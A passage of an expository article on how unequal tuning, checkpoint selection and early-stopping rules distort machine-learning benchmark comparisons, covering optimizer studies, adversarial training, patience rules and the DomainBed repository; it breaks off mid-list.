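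DiLoCo's low failure rate is less impressive given the search ranges in the last row of the table. Its learning rates ranged from 0.0003 to 0.001, while NAdamW's ranged from 0.00001 to 0.005. Someone who already knows roughly where the good values are can choose a narrow range, and random search within it will rarely fail. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues acknowledge that an optimizer with more hyperparameters is at a disadvantage when the number of trials is limited. A wider range is a similar disadvantage, so the experiment doesn't show how much of DiLoCo's low failure rate comes from robustness and how much from a well-chosen search space.

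### Changing the search space

*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) had already found that the search space "may be the single most important factor" behind published rankings of optimizers. Its main example was Adam, the predecessor of AdamW. Both optimizers divide each average gradient by a square root plus a small number, ε, which prevents division by zero. Most researchers leave ε at its default of 0.00000001. But if ε is much larger than the square root, the divisor is nearly the same for every weight, and Adam behaves like momentum, an older optimizer that moves each weight in proportion to an average of its past gradients. Momentum becomes plain gradient descent when past gradients are given no weight. Adam should therefore never do worse than either if its hyperparameters, including ε, are tuned perfectly.

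A well-known 2017 paper by Wilson and co-authors found that Adam was less accurate than plain gradient descent on every task they tried. They tuned only the learning rate and how it falls during training. Choi and colleagues tuned all the optimizers' hyperparameters on seven model and dataset combinations, using tens to hundreds of trials for each, and Adam never did worse than momentum or plain gradient descent.

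With unlimited tuning, this result would be mathematically certain. The experiments show that a realistic number of trials was enough to find the good settings. But every extra hyperparameter makes the search space larger, so tuning ε may not always be the best choice. With only five trials, Adam might do better with the default ε.

Using the same search ranges for every optimizer wouldn't make the comparison fair either. Nesterov's variant of momentum, for instance, tolerates a higher momentum setting than the standard method. Choi and colleagues instead gave each optimizer its own ranges. They first searched widely, then narrowed the ranges and checked that the best values didn't lie at the edges. When a range turned out to be poor, they repeated the wide search. They admit that nobody can measure how much effort goes into choosing a search space, because the first guesses already draw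 on years of experience with particular optimizers.

### When a search can support either conclusion

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) formally defined this problem in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*. They first repeated one of Wilson and co-authors' experiments, which trains a classifier to sort small images into ten categories. With the original grid of learning rates and default values for Adam's other settings, plain gradient descent was more accurate than Adam. When they also tuned Adam's ε, the optimizers performed about equally well.

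The confidence intervals in the original comparison did not reveal the problem, for the same reason that significance tests had failed to reveal the weak recommender baselines.

The definition covers the whole process of reaching a conclusion. A researcher runs one or more searches, each of which produces a log with its settings, random seed and results. A fixed rule then turns the logs into a conclusion, such as "SGD outperforms Adam", where SGD is plain gradient descent on random batches. Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that wants to mislead the researcher. It can choose the grids and seeds, run as many searches as it likes within a time t, and delete any logs it doesn't want the researcher to see. The process is open to deception if the demon could get the researcher to believe a statement p, and could also have got the researcher to believe its opposite. A safe process must satisfy:

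not (◇<sub>t</sub> B p and ◇<sub>t</sub> B not-p)

Here ◇<sub>t</sub> means that the demon can bring something about within time t, and B means that the researcher believes it. The demon represents the worst case, but an honest researcher who copies an unlucky grid from an earlier paper can reach the same false conclusion.

Cooper and colleagues used this framework to design a version of random search and proved that it can't lead to contradictory conclusions within the time limit. The conclusions can still be false, and a researcher who never drew any would also satisfy the condition. In practice, a claim about two methods should hold for every reasonable search space, and authors should withhold it if a plausible change to the grid would reverse it.

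### Counting trials, data or time

Even with good search spaces, researchers have to decide what counts toward the tuning budget. *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, the October 2026 comparison of Muon and AdamW, gave each optimizer 23 configurations on each of four tasks. Two tasks involved training small language models, with 18 million and 34 million parameters, and the other two involved training image classifiers. The researchers then trained each of the best configurations five times.

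They then worked out what would have happened with fewer trials. Regret here means how much worse the best available configuration is than the best of all 23, as measured by the average validation loss over a run. The expected regret was:

| Configurations tried | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

Muon lost more from limited tuning at every budget, though the difference was small after five trials. As with DiLoCo, these numbers depend on which configurations were in the pool. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* warns that equal numbers of candidates "do not equalize search-space coverage or tuning time".

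Muon got much more tuning time than AdamW here, because it processed only 34% to 47% as much data per second. In the time AdamW needed for its 23 configurations, Muon could have tried only about 8 to 11. Based on the table, trying that few would have made Muon's results less than 1.7% worse on average, so the extra tuning time probably had little effect on the main results.

Muon's lower speed mattered much more in the final comparison. With equal amounts of data, Muon had a lower average validation loss than AdamW on all four tasks, by 3% to 4% on the language models and 17% to 22% on the image classifiers. With equal training time, Muon kept its lead on the image classifiers, but AdamW was 3% to 7% better on the language models. The better choice for these language models therefore depends on whether text or processor time is more limited.

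The time comparison depends heavily on the code. The experiments ran a basic version of Muon on a single processor, where Muon's optimizer steps took 56% to 70% of training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW. Faster code or larger batches would reduce Muon's share, so the result doesn't carry over to large models.

AlgoPerf also measures time and has the same difficulty. While preparing the first competition, the organizers found that one framework could be as much as 60% slower than the other on the same workload. With considerable effort, they reduced the differences to at most about 12%. The self-tuning winner beat its baseline by only 8%, and the winner and baseline used different frameworks. Neither framework was faster on every workload, so the differences partly cancelled out.

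### Equal budgets as a guideline

*Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, December 2025) collects guidelines from COSEAL, a research network that studies how to select and configure algorithms. It calls for fair tuning of every method in a study, for example by giving them all the same configuration budget. Researchers who tune their own method extensively, by hand or automatically, should ideally give the baseline the same attention. In AlgoPerf, the tuning to be matched would include the work entrants did before submitting, which no rule about trials can measure.

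Eimer and colleagues suggest comparing new tuning methods with random search given two, four or ten times the resources. If a new tuner only matches random search given twice as many trials, it saves about half the computation, which is easier to interpret than a gain in accuracy. Other benchmark papers could adapt this test by doubling the baseline's tuning budget and checking whether the new method still performs better.

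## Adversarial training: stopping the baseline at its best epoch

A comparison is unfair if one method's score comes from its best checkpoint and the other's from its last, even if both had the same tuning budget. The choice of checkpoint matters little in most of deep learning, because test error usually keeps falling slowly or levels off. Adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool, is an exception because its models can reach their best performance halfway through training and then get much worse.

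### Training on attacked images

An attacker can make a classifier fail by changing an image so slightly that a person would not notice. Adversarial training attacks the training images in this way and teaches the model to classify them correctly anyway. It looks for the weights that give the lowest loss under the worst allowed changes:

minimize over weights: sum over images of [maximum over allowed changes of loss(image + change, correct label)]

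The usual rule allows any change that moves no pixel value by more than ε = 8/255, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so the standard method approximates it by projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a small random change and repeats this step, typically ten times:

new change = clip(old change + α × sign(gradient), −ε, ε)

The gradient here is taken with respect to the pixels, not the weights. Each step moves every pixel by α, often 2/255, in the direction that raises the loss, and the clipping keeps the total change to each pixel within ε. The script then updates the weights using the attacked images. Papers report either robust error, which is the error rate on attacked test images, or robust accuracy, which is 100% minus the robust error.

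In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) used PGD training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while robust error on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. Error on unaltered test images fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so someone tracking only ordinary accuracy would have missed the problem.

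*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined the test images that a model classified correctly under attack at its best epoch but not at its last. The final model still classified the unaltered images correctly, but its safety margin around them had shrunk. Such robust overfitting is less pronounced at an attack strength of ε = 2/255 than at larger values, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025).

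### PGD training against TRADES

TRADES, a method from 2019, trains a model to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked version. At its best checkpoint, PGD training had reached a robust error of 43.2% on CIFAR-10, slightly lower than the 43.4% reported in the TRADES paper. Researchers had typically regarded the TRADES result as a substantial improvement over PGD training.

The standard schedule for PGD training ran for all 200 epochs. The TRADES paper describes 100 epochs, with learning-rate drops at epochs 75 and 90, but its released code stops at epoch 76, one epoch after the first drop. When Rice and colleagues ran all 100 epochs, the checkpoint after that drop was the best, so anyone who followed the paper instead of the code would have trained past it.

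Rice and colleagues also ran the TRADES code on the 200-epoch schedule. With their own version of the PGD attack, the robust errors were:

| Method | Best checkpoint | Average of the last five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 45.0% | 50.6% |

PGD training leads by 1.8 points when both methods use their best checkpoints, and TRADES leads by 0.8 points when both use their last. But a paper that compared the best TRADES checkpoint with the last PGD checkpoint would report a 6.4-point lead for TRADES. Readers would credit that lead to the new loss function, although PGD training gains 8.2 points just from using its best checkpoint instead of its last.

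The often-quoted comparison of 43.2% with 43.4% also mixes two slightly different attacks. With the attack from the TRADES paper, PGD training had an error of 42.3%, and the rerun of TRADES had 44.1%.

Rice and colleagues chose these best checkpoints on the test images, and they report that the published TRADES result also relied on test performance. To measure how much this inflated the scores, they repeated PGD training on a smaller network and held out 1,000 training images for validation. The checkpoint chosen on those images had a test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint on the test set. This 0.2-point difference is much smaller than the 8.2 points that PGD training lost by running to the end, but it is as large as the gap between 43.2% and 43.4%.

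Researchers in this field call the procedure early stopping, although it was post-hoc checkpoint selection, because the models first trained to the epoch cap. A lower epoch cap can have the same effect without checkpoint selection. Rice and colleagues trained a model on a less compute-intensive one-step attack for 50 epochs, with a learning rate that rose and then fell to zero. The final model had a robust error of 53.2%, about the same as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run (53.7%).

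They also tried other remedies for overfitting, such as stronger weight decay and hiding random patches of the images, but none worked better than choosing the right checkpoint. Only adding 500,000 unlabelled images clearly improved the result further, to 40.2% on the smaller network, and even that needed checkpoint selection because the error varied so much between epochs.

### Weight decay differed too

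The two methods differed in more than when they stopped training. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings of 21 methods on CIFAR-10, which ranged from 30 to 300 epochs and used batch sizes from 32 to 256. Only TRADES and the PGD training of Rice and colleagues stopped early. Nine methods, including TRADES, used a weight decay of 0.0002, which Pang and colleagues trace to the 2018 paper that introduced PGD training. Eight, including the version by Rice and colleagues, used 0.0005, and the other four used 0.0001.

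Pang and colleagues trained both methods on the same type of network with different values. The table shows robust accuracy, so higher is better. AutoAttack combines four attacks and is harder to withstand than PGD alone.

| Weight decay | Attack | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | PGD | 52.08% | 54.60% |
| 0.0002 | AutoAttack | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | PGD | 56.60% | 57.41% |
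| 0.0005 | AutoAttack | 52.19% | 53.83% |

TRADES is ahead whenever both methods have the same weight decay, by 0.8 to 2.5 points. But PGD training at 0.0005 beats TRADES at 0.0002 by 2.0 points under the PGD attack. That is close to the lead of 1.8 points that Rice and colleagues had found, and they had probably compared the same two values, since they ran TRADES from its own code. Early stopping explains most of PGD training's improvement, but the higher weight decay probably helped it overtake TRADES. The correction of one unfair comparison had introduced a smaller one in the other direction. (The table gives no spread between runs, so the gap of 0.8 could be chance.)

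Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed with weight decay, at 86.14% and 86.07% for PGD training, so measuring it would not have revealed this problem either. Weight decay also affects when to stop, because models trained with lower values learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner. Pang and colleagues therefore tried lowering the learning rate earlier, before overfitting set in, and a weight decay of 0.0005 still gave the most robust model.

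Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 at a fixed learning rate of 0.1 cut robust accuracy under PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%. Quadrupling the learning rate as well brought it back up to 55.49%. Pang and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to other datasets.

### What changed with generated images

Robust overfitting becomes much weaker when there is enough training data. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 to produce up to 50 million extra images. They trained classifiers with TRADES and chose the best epoch on a validation set. After 400 epochs, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was:

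| Generated images | Best epoch | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 54.57% | 44.89% |
| 20 million | 370 | 63.69% | 63.84% |

With 20 million generated images, early stopping made no real difference. The table also shows how the choice of checkpoint can exaggerate a new method's benefit. The generated images appear to add 19 points at the last checkpoint but add only 9 at the best one, because early stopping alone improves the baseline by 10 points.

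In a related experiment with smaller batches, fewer generated images were enough to remove most of the drop from training past the best epoch. The drop was 5.4 points with 100,000 images, 0.8 with 200,000 and zero with 500,000.

With 20 million generated images, raising the epoch cap from 400 to 2,400 increased final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, the best checkpoint was slightly worse with 800 epochs than with 400. A short cap would therefore limit the accuracy of a method with plenty of data, while a long one would hurt a baseline trained on only the original images without early stopping. Wang and colleagues kept early stopping as their default because it helps when there is little data and does no harm when there is a lot.

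### Best and last checkpoints in recent papers

Many comparisons still use only the original images, so the choice of when to stop training still matters. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) attacked the validation images after every epoch and used the results for early stopping. Other papers report both the best and the last checkpoint, so readers can see how much the ranking depends on that choice.

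In one such paper, *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the optimizer Muon with SGD, the usual choice in this field. On a small network trained against the attack described above, SGD had a robust accuracy of 45.81% at its best checkpoint, against 43.86% for Muon, but at the last checkpoint Muon led by 43.68% to 41.73%. The order also flipped when they trained against two types of attack at once. They chose the best checkpoint on a small validation subset and warn that this may have introduced some bias.

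*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a new method, BETA-AT. BETA-AT performed about as well as the baselines at the best checkpoint and much better at the last one, because it did not suffer from robust overfitting. This is an advantage for someone who cannot set aside any validation images, but for anyone who can set aside 1,000, the best checkpoints are the more relevant comparison.

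A baseline can be weak even when every method's checkpoint is chosen in the same way. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase, with the same optimizer, learning rate, weight decay and epoch cap. They kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on 1,000 held-out images, or 2,000 for the largest dataset. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD training reached 44.33% under AutoAttack and ranked 17th of 21 entries. A version that averaged its weights during training reached 50.49% and ranked first. Pan and Yao say they applied weight averaging to every method, but the separate entry suggests that plain PGD training went without it.

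Plain PGD training had also done better in 2020, when Pang and colleagues got 48.51% from it on the same type of network. The learning-rate schedule may explain part of the difference. Pan and Yao changed the learning rate gradually, while Pang and colleagues lowered it in sudden steps. Rice and colleagues had found that the best checkpoint was worse with gradual schedules. A paper that used 44.33% as its baseline would report a gain about four points larger than if it had used 48.51%.

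### SORA's tuned baselines

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took more care over baselines than most. SORA is a form of fast adversarial training, which saves time by attacking each image in one step instead of ten. One-step training risks a different failure, catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to withstand only the one-step attack and its accuracy under stronger attacks suddenly drops to almost zero. SORA adapts the step size during training to prevent this.

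For the baselines, the team used the original authors' settings on established datasets and adjusted the recommended settings for new ones. They report spending at least as much time tuning many of the baselines as tuning SORA, whereas researchers usually spend more time on their own method. SORA used the same hyperparameters on all six datasets and four types of network.

However, SORA's fixed settings were still tuned, in a search that covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and, to a limited extent, PathMNIST, a set of medical images. SORA's lead was largest on PathMNIST. On one network, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.54%, while two leading fast methods, N-FGSM and AAER, scored 1.90% and 1.89%.

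TissueMNIST, another medical dataset, is a cleaner test because the team did no extra tuning on it for any method. N-FGSM and AAER were both 0.4 to 3.0 points more robust than SORA there on all four networks, although SORA was more accurate on unaltered images.

Teymourian and colleagues acknowledge that some rival methods can come close to SORA when tuned for a particular dataset and network. Their main claim is that SORA works without such tuning, and keeping its settings fixed is a reasonable test of that. To find out which method can reach the highest robust accuracy, they would have to tune every method, including SORA, on each dataset.

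## Patience and epoch caps: a controlled test of stopping rules

In adversarial training, the baseline lost accuracy because it trained for too long. Stopping too soon can also lower a baseline's accuracy, and a stopping rule shared by all methods may end training too early only for those that learn slowly.

### The patience rule

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, give a formal version of the usual rule. Let v(t) be the validation score after epoch t, with higher scores better, T the patience and E the epoch cap. Training stops after the first epoch t for which:

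t = E, or both t > T and v(t − T) ≥ max[v(t − T + 1), …, v(t)]

Training ends at the cap, or earlier if T epochs in a row fail to beat the best score so far. A tie does not count as an improvement. When training ends, the script keeps the best checkpoint.

The rule therefore both ends training and chooses a checkpoint. Some software has a separate setting for each. In *path_boost* (2026), a Python package for making predictions about graphs, the patience determines when training ends, and another setting determines whether the user gets the best model or the last one. Post-hoc checkpoint selection only chooses a checkpoint. If the patience equals the epoch cap, early stopping never ends training early, and both procedures choose the same checkpoint.

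Choosing a poor checkpoint is easier to correct than ending training too soon. If the author saved every checkpoint, someone can choose again, but they can't choose one that training never reached.

### How the patience can decide the winner

As an invented example, suppose that two methods have these validation scores:

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
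| Method A | 60 | 66 | 70 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Method B | 58 | 63 | 65 | 65 | 64 | 65 | 72 | 75 |

With a patience of 3, method B reaches 65 at epoch 3, fails to beat it in epochs 4, 5 and 6, and stops just before its score jumps. Other stopping rules give different results:

| Stopping rule | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Patience 3, cap of 20 epochs | 71 | 65 |
| No early stopping, cap of 6 epochs | 71 | 65 |
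| Patience 4, cap of 7 epochs | 71 | 72 |
| Patience 4, cap of 20 epochs | 71 | 75 |

One more epoch of patience turns a six-point win for A into a four-point win for B. The treatment of ties also matters. If the script counted a tie as an improvement, a patience of 3 would not stop B early, because B equals its best score so far at epochs 4 and 6.

Someone who can train for only six epochs should choose A, and the result under the short cap supports that choice. But it would be wrong to report that A is better in general. Readers would have little reason to doubt that claim, since both methods had the same patience and cap.

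### Prechelt's 14 criteria

Stopping rules trade accuracy against training time. Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, noted that most people chose a rule ad hoc or stopped training by hand. One of Prechelt's validation error curves, from a network that classified types of glass, had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at around epoch 400, unlike the textbook curve, which falls smoothly and then rises. Validation error was lowest at epoch 205. Stopping soon after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, would have cut training time to about a seventh but missed a 1.1% improvement in validation error.

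Prechelt compared 14 stopping criteria of three types:

- GL criteria stop when the validation error is a certain percentage above its lowest value so far.
- PQ criteria divide that percentage by a measure of how fast the training error is still changing, so they tolerate a temporary rise while the network is learning quickly.
- UP criteria stop when the validation error has risen at several successive checks, made every five epochs.

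The UP criteria are the closest of these to today's patience rule, but they compare each check with the previous one, whereas patience compares it with the best score so far.

The experiment covered 12 problems and 12 small network designs, with 1,296 training runs and a cap of 3,000 epochs. Prechelt applied all 14 criteria to each run, so differences between the criteria could not come from the initial weights. In the table, GL2 stops at a 2% rise, UP2 after two successive rises, and PQ3 at a ratio of 3. Time and error are relative to GL2, and the last column gives the share of runs in which the criterion matched the lowest validation error found by any of the 14.

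| Criterion | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP2 | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL2 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| PQ3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |

Going from the fastest criterion to one of the slowest reduced test error by about 4% and took about four times as long. *Early Stopping*, Prechelt's practical guide based on the same runs, advises using a fast criterion unless such a small gain is worth the extra time. That is sensible for someone training one network, but in a benchmark paper a 4% lower error could be the whole claimed improvement, and a baseline trained with a fast criterion would lose that reduction. Even the slowest criterion missed the lowest validation error in a fifth of the runs.

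### Full training against a patience of 20

Apicella and colleagues separated the two functions of the patience rule experimentally. They trained every network to its epoch cap and recorded its validation and test scores after each epoch. They then worked out which checkpoint early stopping and post-hoc selection would each have kept. Both procedures therefore used the same run, but early stopping could not select a checkpoint after its stopping point.

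They used 26 tabular datasets, with between 1,000 and about 45,000 examples each, and two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet-200. On the tabular datasets, they trained networks with one hidden layer for up to 20,000 epochs, varying the network's size from 0.3 to 50 parameters per training example. On the image datasets, they trained ResNet-50. The patience was always 20.

They also varied the training loss and the validation criterion. The training losses were cross-entropy, which is standard for classification, and two alternatives, PolyLoss and C-Loss. The validation criterion was either one of these losses or the score they would report at the end, such as accuracy or macro-F1. Macro-F1 averages the model's score for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

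They measured how much each choice of checkpoint cost:

gap = (best test score in the full run − test score of the chosen checkpoint) ÷ best test score in the full run

A gap of 0.2 means that the chosen checkpoint scored 20% below the best one in the same run. Apicella and colleagues report the 95th percentile, the gap that only the worst 5% of runs exceeded. For tabular data, cross-entropy training and macro-F1 as the final score, the results were:

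| Validation criterion | Post-hoc selection | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.312 | 0.335 |
| PolyLoss | 0.312 | 0.337 |
| C-Loss | 0.218 | 0.387 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.171 | 0.434 |

Selecting checkpoints by macro-F1 worked best after full training and worst under early stopping. The same was true for the other two training losses. Macro-F1 was a good criterion for choosing a checkpoint but a poor one for deciding when to stop training.

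A likely reason is that macro-F1 changes only when a predicted class changes, while cross-entropy also changes with small shifts in the model's confidence. The smallest dataset had only about 135 validation examples, so macro-F1 could easily stay level for 20 epochs while the network was still improving. Training would then stop, because a tie does not count as an improvement.

The reference score is too high, because the best of up to 20,000 noisy test scores is partly luck. This inflates all the gaps, but it can't explain the jump from 0.171 to 0.434, since both procedures were measured against the same reference.

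### Unequal damage from an equal rule

The image results are closer to a benchmark comparison, because one can treat two training losses as competing methods. The table shows the 95th-percentile gap in accuracy, first with post-hoc selection and then with early stopping:

| Validation criterion | Cross-entropy training | C-Loss training |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.183 → 0.183 | 0.432 → 0.904 |
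| C-Loss | 0.016 → 0.016 | 0.075 → 0.205 |
| Accuracy | 0.018 → 0.030 | 0.051 → 0.140 |

With cross-entropy as the validation criterion, early stopping made no difference to the networks trained with cross-entropy. For those trained with C-Loss, the gap rose to 0.904, so in the worst cases the chosen checkpoint had less than a tenth of the best accuracy. Apicella and colleagues suggest that the rule may have ended training before the good checkpoints appeared. Researchers comparing the two losses under this rule could conclude that C-Loss works badly on images, even though the stopping rule caused much of the difference. Monitoring accuracy instead would have reduced the gap, but it would still have been larger for C-Loss than for cross-entropy.

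This supports the invented example only in showing that the same patience can reduce two methods' performance by very different amounts. Apicella and colleagues didn't measure learning speed or rank competing models, and each gap compares a network only with its own best checkpoint. The figures describe bad cases rather than typical ones. The tabular networks were shallow, the image results come from one architecture and two datasets, and no transformers were tested. A patience of 20 is also very short next to a cap of 20,000 epochs, and Errica and colleagues had allowed a patience of at least 500 for graph networks. Apicella and colleagues acknowledge that other patience values could change the results.

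### What a patience of 20 means

Patience is measured in epochs, and the number of training steps in an epoch depends on the size of the dataset. At the batch size of 64 that Apicella and colleagues used for the tables, a patience of 20 epochs allowed about 240 steps without improvement on their smallest dataset and about 10,800 on their largest, 45 times as many.

Hines and Hines (2026), in *ScoreStop*, object that patience has "no interpretable scale". They tested it on boosted decision trees, which add one small tree to the model at each iteration, using four kinds of artificial data. The table shows the iteration at which the chosen model occurred, as a median over 100 repetitions:

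| Patience | Regression | Classification | Ranking | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 47 | 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 57 | 69 | 9 | 40 |
| 20 | 65 | 91 | 24 | 43 |
| 100 | 66 | 99 | 60 | 43 |

For regression and survival, raising the patience from 5 to 100 barely changed the test loss. For ranking, where the model sorts documents by relevance, the same increase cut the excess loss (the loss above that of an ideal model) by 29%, from 0.0236 to 0.0167. The ranking score depends only on the order of the documents, so a new tree can improve the model without changing the score, and macro-F1 has a similar weakness.

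Hines and Hines propose replacing patience with a statistical test of whether the next tree still points towards a lower loss. Their method did better than patience on the artificial ranking task, but a long patience mostly beat it on the other three.

### A survival benchmark without early stopping

Another solution is to train every network for a fixed number of epochs. This is the default in *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark's six models estimate, for example, a patient's risk of dying of breast cancer within five years, accounting for the chance that the patient dies of something else first. Two of the models, DeSurv and DeepHit, are neural networks.

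Sierra and colleagues wanted to tune all the models by the same criterion, the integrated Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted risks over time. Early stopping would have made the choice of hyperparameters also depend on each network's own loss on the same validation data, and this loss was defined differently for the two networks. They therefore turned early stopping off and trained both networks for 300 epochs.

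To check the effect, they repeated the tuning with early stopping and a patience of 20 on METABRIC, a dataset of 1,936 breast-cancer patients. The table shows averages over five test folds. The last three metrics measure how well a model ranks patients by risk.

| Measure | DeSurv, 300 epochs | DeepHit, 300 epochs | DeSurv, early stopping | DeepHit, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Brier score (lower is better) | 0.1519 | 0.1557 | 0.1837 | 0.1633 |
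| Brier score at five years (lower is better) | 0.1291 | 0.1311 | 0.1474 | 0.1352 |
| AUC at five years (higher is better) | 0.7376 | 0.7279 | 0.6985 | 0.7184 |
| Uno's C-index (higher is better) | 0.6411 | 0.6239 | 0.6088 | 0.6072 |
| Antolini's C-index (higher is better) | 0.6790 | 0.6263 | 0.6507 | 0.6692 |

DeSurv was ahead on all five measures with 300 epochs, but DeepHit was ahead on four of them with early stopping. The stopping rule, which many papers would mention only briefly, if at all, changed which network appeared better.

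The evidence for the reversal is weak, though, because it comes from one dataset and the differences are small compared with the variation between folds. For DeSurv with early stopping, the 95% confidence interval of the integrated Brier score runs from 0.1283 to 0.2390. DeSurv's median score was 0.1564, better than DeepHit's 0.1628, so very poor results in one or two folds probably caused the reversal on that measure. By median, DeepHit leads on three measures instead of four.

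It is also unclear why early stopping hurt DeSurv. Sierra and colleagues suspect it biased the tuning towards the networks' own losses, but a patience of 20 may also have been too short for DeSurv. The test used only one patience value, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Is a fixed number of epochs fairer?

Training for 300 epochs is also a choice. Sierra and colleagues took that number from the original DeSurv paper, along with the patience of 20, so both settings were first chosen for one of the two models being compared. DeepHit might do better with 100 epochs or 500. A fixed number of epochs doesn't equalize training even within DeSurv's grid, where the learning rates differ by a factor of up to 20. The batch sizes were 32 and 128, so some configurations took four times as many steps as others in the same 300 epochs.

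One alternative is to train each network until its loss stops falling, as Beskorovainyi (2026) did in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* when comparing two small deep networks with simpler text classifiers. Training ended once the training loss had not improved for ten epochs, or after 200 epochs at most. Because this rule uses the training loss, it checks that training has finished, not that overfitting has begun. With training budgets matched this way, the deep networks were not reliably worse than the simple models based on whole words, though a simple model based on short strings of characters beat them both.

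A fixed cap, by contrast, can lower some methods' accuracy more than others'. In *Who Called?* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which zebra finch in a group made a call, raising the cap from 8 to 60 epochs increased one method's accuracy from 15.0% to 19.9%. Its best checkpoints came between epochs 23 and 55, well after the original cap. A second method did not improve, and a third changed by 1.3 points. The broad conclusions did not change, but a paper that used the 15.0% as a baseline could have claimed a gain of almost five points just by training the same method for longer.

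When a script combines an epoch cap with early stopping, the cap matters only for methods that are still improving when they reach it. Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, examined this in HuggingBench, a benchmark for recommending AI models and datasets to users. Its script checks the validation score every three epochs and stops after five checks without improvement, or at 100 epochs. Podstawski repeated the experiments with three random seeds. With each seed, seven or eight of the 29 settings reached the cap before meeting the early-stopping condition, and 21 of these 23 runs improved with a longer cap. Some settings reached the cap with every seed, and their scores rose by up to 31% with the longer cap. The original cap had not lowered the scores of the other settings.

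The short cap also made a separate fault look more damaging than it was. In three of HuggingBench's data files, facts about one item were attached to another. Correcting the files helped less when the models had more time to train.

Fixed caps make the computing time for a study predictable, and they can be good enough for a rough ranking. *Budgeted Training* (2019) tested this with 100 randomly generated image classifiers, 21 of which could not be trained. It ranked the other 79 after short runs and again after 200 epochs, and the two rankings agreed more closely as the short runs got longer. Researchers who search for new network designs often train each candidate for only 10 to 25 epochs. This may be enough to discard the worst candidates, but a benchmark paper usually has to separate the best few.

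The safest procedure is to give every method a high epoch cap, save the checkpoints and choose among them afterwards. If that takes too much compute, authors can report the epoch of each method's best checkpoint, as Podstawski recommends, and train longer when that epoch is near the cap. If they use a patience rule, they can double the patience and see whether the ranking changes.

Training for longer may mean starting again, because many scripts lower the learning rate on a schedule that spans the whole planned run. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* compared two runs with schedules of different lengths. The longer run reached a median validation error of 22.6% and the shorter one 22.7%, a difference that was hard to distinguish from chance. But, as in the optimizer comparisons, the longer run looked slower until its learning rate had fallen. A patience rule based on progress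 in the middle of training could therefore stop the longer run early, even though it would have finished just as well.

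## DomainBed: a shared repository with one search and three selection rules

Early stopping and hyperparameter tuning both assume that the validation data resemble the test data. Domain generalization violates this assumption by design, because a model trains on data from several sources, called domains, and then has to work on a domain it has never seen. PACS, a standard dataset, has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four domains: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three domains and test on the fourth, repeating the process until each domain has been the test domain.

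This makes it hard to choose hyperparameters. If sketches are the test domain, validation images from the other three domains show how well a model handles more photos, paintings and cartoons, but this may not predict much about how well it handles sketches. Validating on sketches would be more informative, but then the test domain would no longer be unseen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) noted that some papers did not explain how hyperparameters were chosen, so readers could not rule out the use of test data.

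Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a repository of methods and data that also includes the hyperparameter search and the rules for choosing a model. The first version covered nine methods. For the version published in 2021, they trained 58,000 models to compare 14 methods on seven image datasets.

### One search and three rules

The simplest method is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training on all the training domains pooled together. Many of the 13 specialised methods add a penalty:

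training loss = average loss over all examples + λ × penalty for differences between domains

For each method and test domain, the script draws 20 random configurations from fixed distributions. Learning rates for ResNet-50, the network used on five of the datasets, range from 0.00001 to about 0.0003. Every method trains for the same number of steps on a given dataset. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new configurations, initial weights and data splits.

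They then chose among the 20 configurations by three rules:

- Training-domain validation takes the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.
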